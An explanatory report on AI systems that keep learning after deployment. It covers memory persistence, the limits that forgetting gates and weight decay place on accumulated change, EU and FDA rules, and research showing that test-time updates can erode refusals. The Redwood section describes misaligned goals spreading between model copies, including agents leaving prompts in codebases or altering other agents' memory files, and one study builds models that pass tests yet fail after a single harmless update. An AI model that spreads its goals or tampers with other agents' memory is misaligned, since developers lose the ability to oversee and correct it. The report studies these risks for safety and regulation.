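Storage may matter most for how far a model can move beyond its tested abilities. Steven Byrnes, whom the LessWrong post cites, thinks language models probably can't do the kind of learning that has let people invent one new field after another since 30,000 BC. If they can, he thinks it will take continual weight updates, because models struggle with large bodies of unfamiliar, interrelated material in their context. If he is right, weight updates could take a model further from its tested abilities than text memory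 can. According to the post, readable updates with limited effects may still be enough for most on-the-job learning.

Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because a personality stored as text is easier to spread. An agent whose acquired personality consists of a few files could copy them and start new agents with the same files in context. To spread a personality that exists only in weights, an agent would have to steal the weights, which are much larger and usually better protected.

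### Four cases

The table compares four memories. The entries describe typical arrangements, and an operator could set up most of them differently.

| Memory | Stored as | How long it lasts | Whose use it affects | Readable | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer, reset after each document | weights | seconds or minutes | one request | no | happens automatically |
| Memory file, reloaded for years | text | years | one user or a team | yes | edit or delete the entry |
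| Personal adapter, updated nightly | weights | indefinitely | one user | no | load an earlier copy |
| Recurrent state in an agent session of several weeks | fast weights | up to several weeks | whoever relies on the agent | no | load an earlier copy or start again |

The storage view groups the TTT layer with the nightly adapter, although the TTT layer starts every document in its tested state and the adapter may be in its tested state only on the first day. The recurrent state is also a problem for this view, because the slow weights never change and the agent is therefore usually described as a fixed model reading a long context.

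Context vanishes when the session ends, but that is little reassurance if the session lasts for weeks. An agent that processes 50 tokens a second would update its recurrent state about 90 million times in three weeks, far more than in the 8,000-token tests of Gated DeltaNet. By then the state may no longer hold information from the first day, but an operator can't tell from its age alone.

Duration is a better test in these cases, but it can't distinguish the memory file from the adapter, since both last for years. Suppose each assistant gradually becomes too deferential to its user. The owner of the file can look for entries that might be responsible and delete them. The owner of the adapter can restore a version from an earlier night, but this loses everything the model has learned since, and the owner may have to try several versions to find a good one. The adapter is more worrying, as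 the storage view holds, but the reason is that it is harder to inspect and correct.

Duration, scope, readability and reversibility together are therefore a better test of persistence than storage or duration alone. An operator can use duration and scope to estimate how much use a change could affect. If a person starts five chats a day, one entry in their file influences up to 5 × 365 × 3 = 5,475 sessions in three years. A bad write to a memory shared by a million daily users influences a million sessions within a day. Readability affects the chance that someone notices the problem in time, and reversibility affects how hard it is to correct.

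With four properties, there is no longer a clear dividing line, so someone has to weigh them against one another. The properties also leave out how large a change can be. That is a central concern of the LessWrong post, which distinguishes "bounded" updates from those that let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. A nightly adapter with a strict limit on its effects could be safer than a memory file that gives an agent new tools and instructions.

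### Goals that change or spread during use

Safety researchers worry most about lasting changes to an agent's goals. The LessWrong post describes three ways this could happen, none of which strictly requires updating the model's weights.

An agent that keeps learning during deployment may learn whatever behavior its tasks reward. Developers can choose training data with safety in mind, but nobody selects a deployed agent's experiences for safety. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. For agents that update their weights, it suggests a small amount of regular training in good character, perhaps daily.

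An agent may also revise its goals by thinking about them. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see several values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for example, subsume many ordinary moral intuitions under the aim of maximizing welfare. An agent that has to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the other. A chatbot without memory can reason this way too, but it loses its conclusion when the chat ends, whereas an agent with lasting memory could save the conclusion in text or weights and start from it the next day. How likely this is remains disputed, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger it.

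Goals could then pass from one copy of a model to another through a shared memory or shared weight updates. Coding agents working on the same task already share an instruction file. Copies can also influence one another through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other chats.

In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers the spread of bad goals during deployment the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims in the near future. A model that acquires bad goals in use needs less skill at deception than one that had them from the start, because it doesn't have to hide them during training and testing. The goals might first appear in very few copies, perhaps only on ambitious real-world tasks that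 no test imitated. Long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has one benefits from getting other copies to work toward it.

Most of the channels Redwood describes do not change the weights. An agent might leave text in a shared codebase that prompts later agents to behave as it did, with or without intending to. A more capable agent might break into the company's systems and alter other agents' memory files or system prompts. Redwood mentions training during use only as a speculative future channel. It also worries, somewhat tentatively, that agents could pass on bad tendencies through innocent-looking text, which would make being able to read the text less useful.

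Redwood's real-world example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, a trait that spread through public posts. This is good evidence that text can carry a change in behavior from one session to many others, but much weaker evidence about goals, since adopting a name and a manner takes no planning and the behavior was public. Redwood thought hostile spread was quite unlikely with the models of the time because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

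Redwood also reviewed five companies' risk reports and model documentation, all for models since superseded. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread. It relied largely on the model's inability to carry out long plans undetected, and its overall assessment didn't mention the subject again. Redwood wants companies to ask whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its use, instead of assuming that the initial ones are representative.

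That would mean testing systems after different histories of use, as well as at the start. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests varying the order in which a simulated user reveals things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings, then checking whether the system becomes steadily more certain of something it never established. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robots that keep learning. Such a robot partly determines which experiences it will have, so a fixed set of test tasks is a poor guide to how it will develop.

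### How the law treats systems that keep learning

Lawmakers have mostly distinguished instead between changes the developer planned and those it didn't. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, has to assess it against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

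The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, adds that the original assessment must have covered the changes. It describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording doesn't mention weights or context, so it could arguably include an agent that rewrites its own notes.

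No provider has had to rely on the exception yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties that were due to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks each amendment to the Act, shows no change to the wording on continued learning.

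Much depends on how broadly a provider may describe its planned changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes this as a strategic choice for providers. In its reading, learning from users can fall under the exception only while the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. The provider couldn't list a nightly adapter's future weights, because they depend on what the user will do. It would have to specify the update procedure and limits on the results, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, and check that the adapter stays within them.

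CERRE's suggestions for official guidance also group changes together regardless of where they are stored. Their list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes fine-tuning, new tools, altered safety filters and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. In one of the examples, a hospital uses a system to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second system uses these estimates to set its alarms after the operation. The first system's provider makes a planned update that improves its estimates for elderly patients. The second system may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because it receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on.

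The exception helps little with general-purpose assistants, which would hold most of the memories in the table. As CERRE notes, these systems generally have no initial assessment for a fixed purpose, so a later change can't be judged against a baseline. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

US rules for medical devices take a similar approach in more detail. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined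 Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a company has to specify and validate the changes up front and then carry them out exactly as planned. This suits a periodic update with a known test better than a device that learns something different from each patient.

Whether a change was planned in advance is a sensible criterion for testing, because evaluators have a chance to consider planned changes. The criterion doesn't cover how long a change lasts or how readable it is, but both affect what a provider can credibly promise. A reset after every document is easy to describe and check, while a promise about the thousandth nightly update is much harder to support.

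General-purpose models that learn in use are even harder to regulate. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 select models for regulation partly by the computing power used to train them. Training compute is a less reliable sign of what a model can do if the model gains abilities in use. An audit before release would also miss abilities that a model picked up later, for example in a university laboratory.

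Wilf-Townsend accepts that learning during use may be only better memory, in which case regulators might have little to worry about. This analysis asks whether use changes a model's abilities or tendencies, which is more useful than asking where the change is stored. But Redwood's examples suggest that memory isn't safe by default, because text can change tendencies too.

Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change unintentionally and is the least able of the three to detect it. The developer knows the most about such failures but no longer controls the model. Regulators could monitor each user's version, which would raise privacy concerns, or restrict how developers allow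 their models to change.

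## How far forgetting gates and decay limit accumulated change

Forgetting gates make old writes fade as new ones arrive. This provably limits a learning model's total change, whatever its users type, but only under assumptions that most trained models don't enforce. A provider that has to describe the model's future changes in advance would want such a limit.

### The limit on a decaying memory

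Let *D*ₜ be the change stored after token *t*, starting from zero, and let *u*ₜ be the write at that token:

*D*ₜ = α*D*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ.

Suppose that α is a fixed number below 1 and that no write is larger than *U*. (The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Substituting the formula into itself gives

*D*ₜ = *u*ₜ + α*u*ₜ₋₁ + α²*u*ₜ₋₂ + …

A sum can't be larger than the sizes of its terms added together, so *D* never exceeds

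*U*(1 + α + α² + …) = *U*/(1 − α).

This limit on *D* doesn't depend on the length of the text, because once *D* reaches it, the gate removes *U* at every token, which is as much as the largest write can add.

The half-life of a write, the number of tokens after which half of it is left, is ln 2/(−ln α). With *U* = 0.01:

| α | Limit on *D* | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 69 |
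| 0.999 | 10 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 6,930 |

For α near 1, the limit is about 1.44 times *U* times the half-life. A longer memory therefore requires allowing a larger total change or making each write smaller.

*D* approaches the limit only if nearly all the writes point in the same direction. If the writes all had size *U* but random, unrelated directions, the typical size of *D* would be *U*/√(1 − α²), which is 0.07 for α = 0.99 and 0.7 for α = 0.9999. Real text presumably falls between these two cases, and a long text on one theme would come closer to the limit.

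Momentum raises the limit. Titans keeps a running total of gradients, of which a share μ carries over to the next token. If each new gradient term is at most *U* and μ is a fixed number below 1, the same argument limits the running total to *U*/(1 − μ). The layer writes that total to its memory, so the limit on what the memory has stored becomes

*U*/((1 − α)(1 − μ)).

With α = 0.99 and μ = 0.9, this is 10 instead of 1. Momentum also delays the fading, because each gradient keeps adding to the memory after its own token. Its contribution grows to nearly eight times its initial size over the next 24 tokens before it starts to shrink.

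### Gates that approach 1 and writes that grow

A learned gate depends on the input, so α differs from token to token. The limit still holds if every gate stays below a fixed cap such as 0.999, which then replaces α in the formula. Keeping every gate below 1 isn't enough, because the gates could approach 1 too quickly. If they were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product of any number of them would stay above one half. More than half of every write would then remain forever, and writes in the same direction would add up without limit.

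Few gates have such a cap. Loo and colleagues let ParaTTT's gate take any value up to and including 1. Kimi K3's gate has a lower limit instead. According to Yu and colleagues, its logarithm can't go below −5, so the layer always keeps at least 0.7 percent of its state from one token to the next. This limits how fast the memory can forget, but not how long it can remember. A text that kept the gates close to 1, by accident or by design, could in principle switch off the forgetting.

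The size of the writes also needs attention. In Gated DeltaNet, a write depends on the error of recall, β(*v* − α*S k*), which includes what the memory already returns. A larger memory can therefore produce larger writes, which seems to break the argument. Rearranging the update shows when it doesn't:

*S*′ = α*S*(*I* − β*k k*ᵀ) + β*v k*ᵀ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the key has length 1 and β is between 0 and 2, multiplying by the part in parentheses never enlarges the memory. Only the last term adds anything, so *U* is the largest possible value of β times the length of *v*. But if the key had length 2 and β were 1, each write would multiply whatever the memory held under that key by 1 − 4 = −3. Repeating the key would make the memory explode, and a gate of 0.99 would hardly slow it down.

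For ParaTTT, whose memory is a two-layer network, Loo and colleagues prove a limit on the second layer. They cap the gates at ᾱ and the learning rates at η̄, and restrict the layer's inputs to length 1. The stored change then stays below

η̄(*V* + *w*₀)/(1 − ᾱ),

where *V* is the largest size of a value and *w*₀ the largest size of the layer's trained weights. The first layer is harder to limit because its gradients pass through the second, so growth in one layer makes the writes to the other larger. Their proof implies a limit for the first layer too, but for large values of η̄/(1 − ᾱ) it grows roughly as the cube of that ratio. The trained models have no cap on their gates below 1, so neither limit strictly applies to them.

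### Which weights the memory decays to

Limiting what the memory has stored limits its drift from the weights that testers evaluated only if the memory decays back to those weights. ParaTTT's memory does, but the Titans gate shrinks the trained starting weights along with what the memory has stored.

Suppose the starting weights have size 5 and the limit on stored content is 1. ParaTTT's weights can then move at most 1 away from their tested values. Titans' weights can move up to 6 away, and even if the text contained nothing worth storing, they would end up at zero, which is 5 away. Gated DeltaNet avoids this problem because its matrix starts at zero.

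Letting weights decay to their trained values rather than to zero doesn't seem to hurt performance. Loo and colleagues compared the two in models with 340 million parameters. Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) was 32.6 when a second layer started at zero and decayed to zero, and 29.1 when it started from trained weights and decayed to those, but they trained each version only once.

### What the limit leaves out

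A small change in the weights can have a large effect on a model's behavior, so the limit on *D* doesn't limit how much the behavior changes. Storing facts made Saka's small model noticeably worse at mathematics, although the updated weights had changed by only about half a percent.

The half-life also doesn't determine how long content stays in memory if the text keeps repeating it. With α = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 tokens. If a phrase causes a write of size *U* every 69 tokens, half of the stored amount remains each time the phrase returns, so the amount eventually cycles between *U* just before each write and 2*U* just after it.

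The model's own output can provide the repetition. If a stored change makes the model write more formally, the layer then reads formal text and stores more of the same. Suppose that through this loop each token writes back 1 percent of the current change. Then

*D*ₜ = 0.99*D*ₜ₋₁ + 0.01*D*ₜ₋₁ = *D*ₜ₋₁,

and the change never fades. It still can't exceed *U*/(1 − α), so a gate can limit how large a change becomes without limiting how long it lasts.

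### Gates in trained models

Loo and colleagues measured the gates of two ParaTTT models on ordinary web text. They took the median gate in each of the 24 layers. The median of these values was 0.96 in both models, which corresponds to a half-life of 17 tokens. The layers differed widely. In the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the layer medians ranged from 0.39, where a write loses more than half its strength at the next token, to 0.998, where its half-life is about 350 tokens.

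The median gate can overstate how much of a write remains, because the fraction that remains is the product of all the gates since the write. If a gate is 0.999 on 99 tokens out of 100 and 0.1 on the other, the memory keeps 9 percent of a write after 100 tokens, whereas using the median gate for every token would give 90 percent. A few tokens that nearly clear the memory may cause most of the forgetting, and the memory would keep more from a text without such tokens.

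Yu and colleagues looked at much larger models. Their method, DASC, leaves out the parts of a model's fast-weight state that forget quickly, which saves space on servers that store copies of the state. They define a part's retention horizon as the number of tokens until only 0.1 percent of a write is left, which is about ten half-lives. A part is a whole matrix in Qwen3-Next and a single matrix column in the Kimi models, where each number of the key has its own gate. The last column of the table shows how many times more saved states fit into the same memory if the server leaves out every part with a horizon of up to 512 tokens.

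| Model | Median gate | Median horizon in tokens | Gain in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 0.471 | 9 | 28.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.942 | 116 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.969 | 219 | 2.5 |

Most of Kimi Linear's state is thus replaced within a sentence or two, but roughly a quarter of Kimi K3's state and more than a third of Qwen3-Next's have horizons above 512 tokens. If the line between fast and slow is set at 64 tokens, 98 percent of Kimi K3's matrices contain both fast and slow columns.

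Yu and colleagues estimated these horizons from the model's weights, using one typical gate input for the whole model instead of real text. They checked the ranking against the gates they observed on real conversations and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. The estimates are therefore a good guide to which parts retain information longest, but a particular text could make any part retain it for longer than estimated.

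When the fast parts were left out with a cutoff of 16 tokens, Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next scored within 1.3 percentage points of normal on six tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and memory for conversations. With a cutoff of 64, Kimi Linear fell from 60.7 to 54.0 percent on the 2026 AIME. In both Kimi models, keeping the slow parts worked better than keeping an equal number of randomly chosen parts in all 15 comparisons, but in Qwen3-Next the choice made no consistent difference. The slow parts of the Kimi models, where old text has the longest influence, therefore seem to contribute more to performance.

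### Rebuilding the state from recent text

One could test more directly whether old writes still have influence by removing them. Two methods for speeding up servers happen to do this. When a new request shares only the beginning of an old one, a server normally loads a copy of the fast weights saved at the end of the shared text. One of the two methods, *Tail-Replay* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), instead starts from an empty state and processes only the last 5 or 10 percent of the shared text, so the rebuilt matrices contain no writes from earlier text.

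They tested three hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and attention on LongBench and RULER, with texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For comparison, they set the fast weights to zero without rebuilding them. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model and test | Normal state | Zero | Last 5% | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, LongBench | 42.6 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RULER | 98.7 | 29.9 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
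| Qwen3.5-4B, LongBench | 37.4 | 27.1 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, RULER | 96.0 | 41.5 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B, LongBench | 31.7 | 15.9 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B, RULER | 81.2 | 21.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 |

The models clearly need their fast weights. When these were erased, Qwen3.6-27B's score for following a chain of variables through a text of 8,000 tokens fell from 100 to 1 percent. Rebuilding the state from the last 5 percent of the text brought the score back to 100 percent. Even with the fast weights erased, the model still scored about 90 percent when searching for a single hidden fact, a task that erasure had also barely affected in Yu and colleagues' test.

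The same group's other method, SuffixReplay, needs even less. In Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, the server stores the layers' inputs for only the last four of every 64 tokens and rebuilds the state from the most recent stored inputs. With 16 stored positions, which reach back about 250 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B kept 99 percent of its normal performance on both benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B needed 128 positions, reaching back about 2,000 tokens, to do as well.

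OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept only 91 percent of its normal score on RULER, even with 512 positions. When it had to follow variables through 128,000 tokens, it kept 41 percent with 16 positions and 82 percent with 512. Older text apparently still affects this model's state. But skipping 15 of every 16 tokens must account for some of the loss, because the model also scored below normal on 8,000-token texts, where 512 positions reach back over most or all of the text.

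For the Qwen models, these results suggest that after a session of several weeks the fast weights would mostly reflect the last few thousand tokens. The results don't show that the model as a whole has forgotten the rest, because both methods keep the attention layers' cache for the entire text. The stored inputs also come from the original reading, when the model had all the earlier text available, so an early instruction can still influence the rebuilt state. The benchmarks measure only whether answers are right, so a model could score just as well while an early conversation still affected its tone or its willingness to refuse a request.

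As in Zhao and Jones's experiment, losing old content doesn't bring the weights closer to their starting values. Even if a memory retains nothing from before this morning, its weights can still be as far from their tested values as the gate allows.

### Pulling weights back towards an anchor

Plain decay shrinks the change to every weight in a matrix by the same factor. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pulls some weights back harder than others. The model takes photographs of a moving scene and draws it from a new angle at another moment, using the large-chunk TTT layers described earlier. Those layers have no weight decay, and Ma and colleagues found that the layers overfit and drifted when the model split its input into several chunks.

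Their remedy adds a second step after each gradient step. If θ′ stands for the weights after the gradient step, the layer moves them to

θ″ = θ′ − λ*F*(θ′ − θ*),

where θ* is a set of reference weights called the anchor, λ is the strength of the pull, and *F* contains an importance score for each weight. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights an earlier task depends on. Here, however, *F* is a running average based on how much each weight has changed in recent chunks. A weight counts as important because the memory has been using it, which says nothing about whether the model's trained skills or refusals depend on it.

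With a fixed anchor, this is decay with a separate α for each weight, equal to 1 − λ*F*. A weight with an importance near zero has an α near 1 and almost no limit on its drift. This matters for slow, steady changes. Suppose a weight moves by *u* in the same direction at every chunk. In the version that averages the size of the updates, *F* settles at *u* and the weight stops about 1/λ from the anchor. In the version that averages their squares, *F* settles at *u*² and the weight stops only at about 1/(λ*u*). If λ were 0.1 and *u* 0.01, these distances would be 10 and 1,000, and halving *u* would double the second one. The slowest drift would therefore go furthest. (This ignores the rescaling that large-chunk layers apply to their weights.)

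The choice of anchor made a large difference to image quality, which Ma and colleagues measured in decibels of PSNR (higher means closer to the real picture). All models in the table used four chunks of 2,048 tokens in both training and inference.

| Anchor | PSNR |
|---|---|
| No pull | 26.9 |
| Weights at the start of the current chunk | 27.0 |
| Starting weights, fixed | 28.3 |
| Moving average of past weights | 29.8 to 30.0 |

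The moving-average anchor gave the best picture quality, but it does not limit how far the weights can drift. The average follows the weights, so if the updates keep pushing one way, both can end up any distance from where they started. The pull toward the anchor only slows the drift. That suits a memory that has to keep up with a changing scene, but an operator who wanted the model to stay near its tested weights would need the fixed anchor, which scored about 1.6 decibels lower. Four chunks are also far too few to show what either anchor does over months of use.

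### Enforcing a limit

The bound *U*/(1 − α) is guaranteed to hold only if the software enforces its assumptions. A designer could cap the gate by multiplying its learned value by 0.999. The layer would also have to normalize its keys and scale down any write larger than *U*. A layer with momentum would need a cap on μ as well. The memory would have to decay towards the tested weights or another fixed anchor.

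A more direct way to limit the accumulated change *D* is to measure its size, |*D*|, after every write and multiply *D* by *R*/|*D*| whenever that size exceeds a chosen limit *R*. This keeps |*D*| at or below *R* whatever the gates and writes do. The limit applies to each matrix separately, so in a model with 768 fast-weight matrices, as in Qwen3.5-4B, the combined change could still reach √768 *R*, or about 28*R*. Large-chunk TTT layers already rescale their weights, but this is a much weaker constraint because it fixes the size of the weights, not their distance from the starting values. Writes can therefore still replace everything the memory started with.

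Any such limit means losing some memory. A cap of 0.99 on the gates would reduce the half-life in ParaTTT's slowest layer from about 350 tokens to 69. This may be why designers let training set the gates, even close to 1. Kimi Linear's short horizons and the success of rebuilding from recent text result from such training. Both were observed in particular models on ordinary text and benchmarks, and another round of training or an unusual input could change them.

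Even a strictly enforced limit *R* on how far the weights can move doesn't directly limit how much the model's behavior can change. To guarantee anything about behavior, a developer would need to know the worst effect that any weight change of size *R* could have. Testers can try random changes of that size, but in a matrix with thousands of entries, these will almost always miss the few directions that do the most damage. Gradient steps aren't random, and input text could push the weights in one of those directions.

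## What updates during use do to trained-in safety behavior

Developers adjust a chat model's weights to teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, and an update during use can change the same weights. Researchers have tested whether this training survives by taking gradient steps on the ordinary weights or LoRA adapters of safety-trained models, then checking what the models refuse. The evidence on TTT layers and Titans-type memories is only indirect.

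### A few steps on the user's own request

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) includes a case without an attacker. The model takes one to ten gradient steps on predicting the words of a request, answers with the changed weights, and then returns to the original ones. It trains only on the request, which has no special wording to get around the model's safety training.

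Seven models each responded ten times to each of 50 harmful requests. A request counted as answered if another language model judged at least one of the ten responses harmful. On average, the models answered 4 percent of the requests without updates and 17 percent with updates to a LoRA adapter. The share of individual responses that were harmful rose from about 1 to 8 percent.

The 17 percent is the average of each model's worst result among four settings. For each setting, the table gives the percentage of requests answered at least once.

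| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

When every model gets the same number of steps, the average is at most 13 percent. The worst of four results also partly reflects chance, since each request counts for 2 percentage points. But chance can't plausibly explain the increase for Qwen2.5 7B, which answered one request without updates and 19 after a single step.

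Oddly, more training seems to do less damage. One possible reason is that repeated steps on one short text can make a model produce repetitive or broken text, which the researchers counted as safe. That rule was reasonable because the judge tended to misclassify such text as harmful, as it did with all 50 broken outputs in a separate check. But if broken text explains the lower numbers, they aren't evidence that the model's refusals recovered.

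The two largest models changed little. Llama3 70B went from answering two requests to answering at most four, and Qwen3 32B never answered more than one. Size may offer some protection, but the researchers reused training settings from the smaller models instead of tuning them for the large ones. Qwen3 32B was less stable on a different set of 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, where the share it answered rose from 10 to 25 percent, while Llama3 70B stayed at 2 percent.

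The researchers repeated the test through Tinker, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. Neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B answered any of the requests after five or ten steps, and fewer steps also had no effect. In their own runs, Qwen3 8B had answered 16 percent after one step, so the result seems to depend on details of the training setup. Deliberate attacks that exploited the updates were far more successful, including against the larger models and through Tinker.

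### Why predicting a request might weaken refusals

The training text in this experiment contains a request but no answer, so the loss doesn't reward the model for complying. The weaker refusals are a side effect, like the changed output for input 5 in the introduction's one-weight model. Safety training may be especially easy to disturb this way. According to earlier research cited in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where the model begins either to refuse or to help.

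Antonelli and colleagues think that the updated models become more compliant in general, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of their results fit this. Llama3 8B refused 30 percent of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects before any update, but only 10 percent after two steps. Qwen2.5 7B, however, refused harmless requests slightly more often after one step, even though it answered more harmful requests in that setting than in any other, so general compliance can't be the whole explanation.

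The software discarded the changed weights after each answer, so the next user got the original model, but the person who made the harmful request already had the answer.

Because of the reset, testers can check for this harm as Antonelli and colleagues did, by running the whole procedure, including the updates, on as many requests as they like. Results from testing a model with updates switched off may not hold with them on.

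### Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and keeps the resulting weight changes from one problem to the next. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. After 250 training steps on competition mathematics, they measured how often the models gave harmful answers to three sets of prompts.

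The rate changed by at most 3 percentage points in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the other two, it fell from 40 to 34 percent and from 35 to 5 percent. Therefore, hundreds of updates on a narrow, harmless subject do not necessarily weaken a model's refusals.

The result was different when the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions to the mathematics problems. The rate rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points, on the one set of harmful prompts for which they report results. The largest increase was in Llama-3B, from 4 to 20 percent. Its final mathematics score was also lower, at 16.9 percent instead of 31.5.

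Khattar and colleagues suggest that the updates rewarded the models for following instructions, and that this carried over to harmful instructions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The method finds the majority answer by comparing the last word of each response, which works for mathematics but makes little sense for a request to write a letter. The runs with added instructions were also longer, at 350 steps. Whatever the cause, an assistant in daily use gets both mathematics problems and other instructions, so a safety test run after updates on mathematics alone could be misleading.

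When the training included harmful prompts, the updates mostly strengthened a model's existing tendency to refuse or comply. Deliberate attacks made some models considerably more harmful.

### Two models that pass the same tests

All of these experiments ran the updates and then tested the result. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that testing the original model's outputs, however thoroughly, cannot guarantee how the model will behave after a harmless update.

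A model with two weights is enough to show why. It multiplies its input by both of them:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x*.

In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, *w*₁ is 0.1 and *w*₂ is 10. The product is 1 in both, so each model returns the number it receives, and a tester who sees only outputs cannot tell them apart.

Now train both on one example, with input 1 and target 2. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01. Both models return 1, so the error is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, because the other weight determines how strongly a change affects the output. One step gives

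model A: *w*₁ = 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01 and *w*₂ = 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01, so *f*(1) = 1.02;

model B: *w*₁ = 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.001, so *f*(1) = 2.00.

The same step changed model B's output about 50 times as much as model A's. For a small step on this example, the output changes by roughly 0.01 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which is 0.02 for model A and 1.00 for model B. Output tests measure the product of the weights, but the size of the change from training depends on the sum of their squares.

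Model B has learned faster than model A, but it now returns 10.00 for the input 5, while model A returns 5.10. If 10 were a forbidden answer to that input, model B would have passed every possible test before the update and then failed after one step on an unrelated example.

The theorem generalizes this example to any list of forbidden answers to particular inputs and any set of training examples, however harmless. A model is aligned in the paper's sense if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and robust if it still gives none after one gradient step of any size on the training examples. Bakman and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that an aligned model need not be robust, and that testers can't establish robustness from the model's outputs before the step, however many questions they ask. Their proof rescales two matrices much as the example rescales two weights. The number of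 forbidden answers that can appear after the step has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

Given the theorem, testers can either look inside the model, which is easy with two weights and very hard with billions, or carry out the update and test the resulting model. The second option works well for an update they know in advance. But a model that keeps learning from its users will get updates that nobody can list. The theorem applies again to each new version, so passing every test after the hundredth update would not guarantee good behavior after the next.

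### Ordinary models after one harmless step

Because a theorem about what is possible doesn't show what usually happens, Bakman and colleagues compared ordinary versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with versions they built to fail after an update. They updated each model with one gradient step on 32 harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to a set of harmful requests and the percentage of correct answers to trivia questions, which they used to measure honesty.

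| Model | Safe, before | Safe, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama, specially built | 95.4 | 8.5 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Mistral, specially built | 94.8 | 4.4 | 61.4 | 12.6 |

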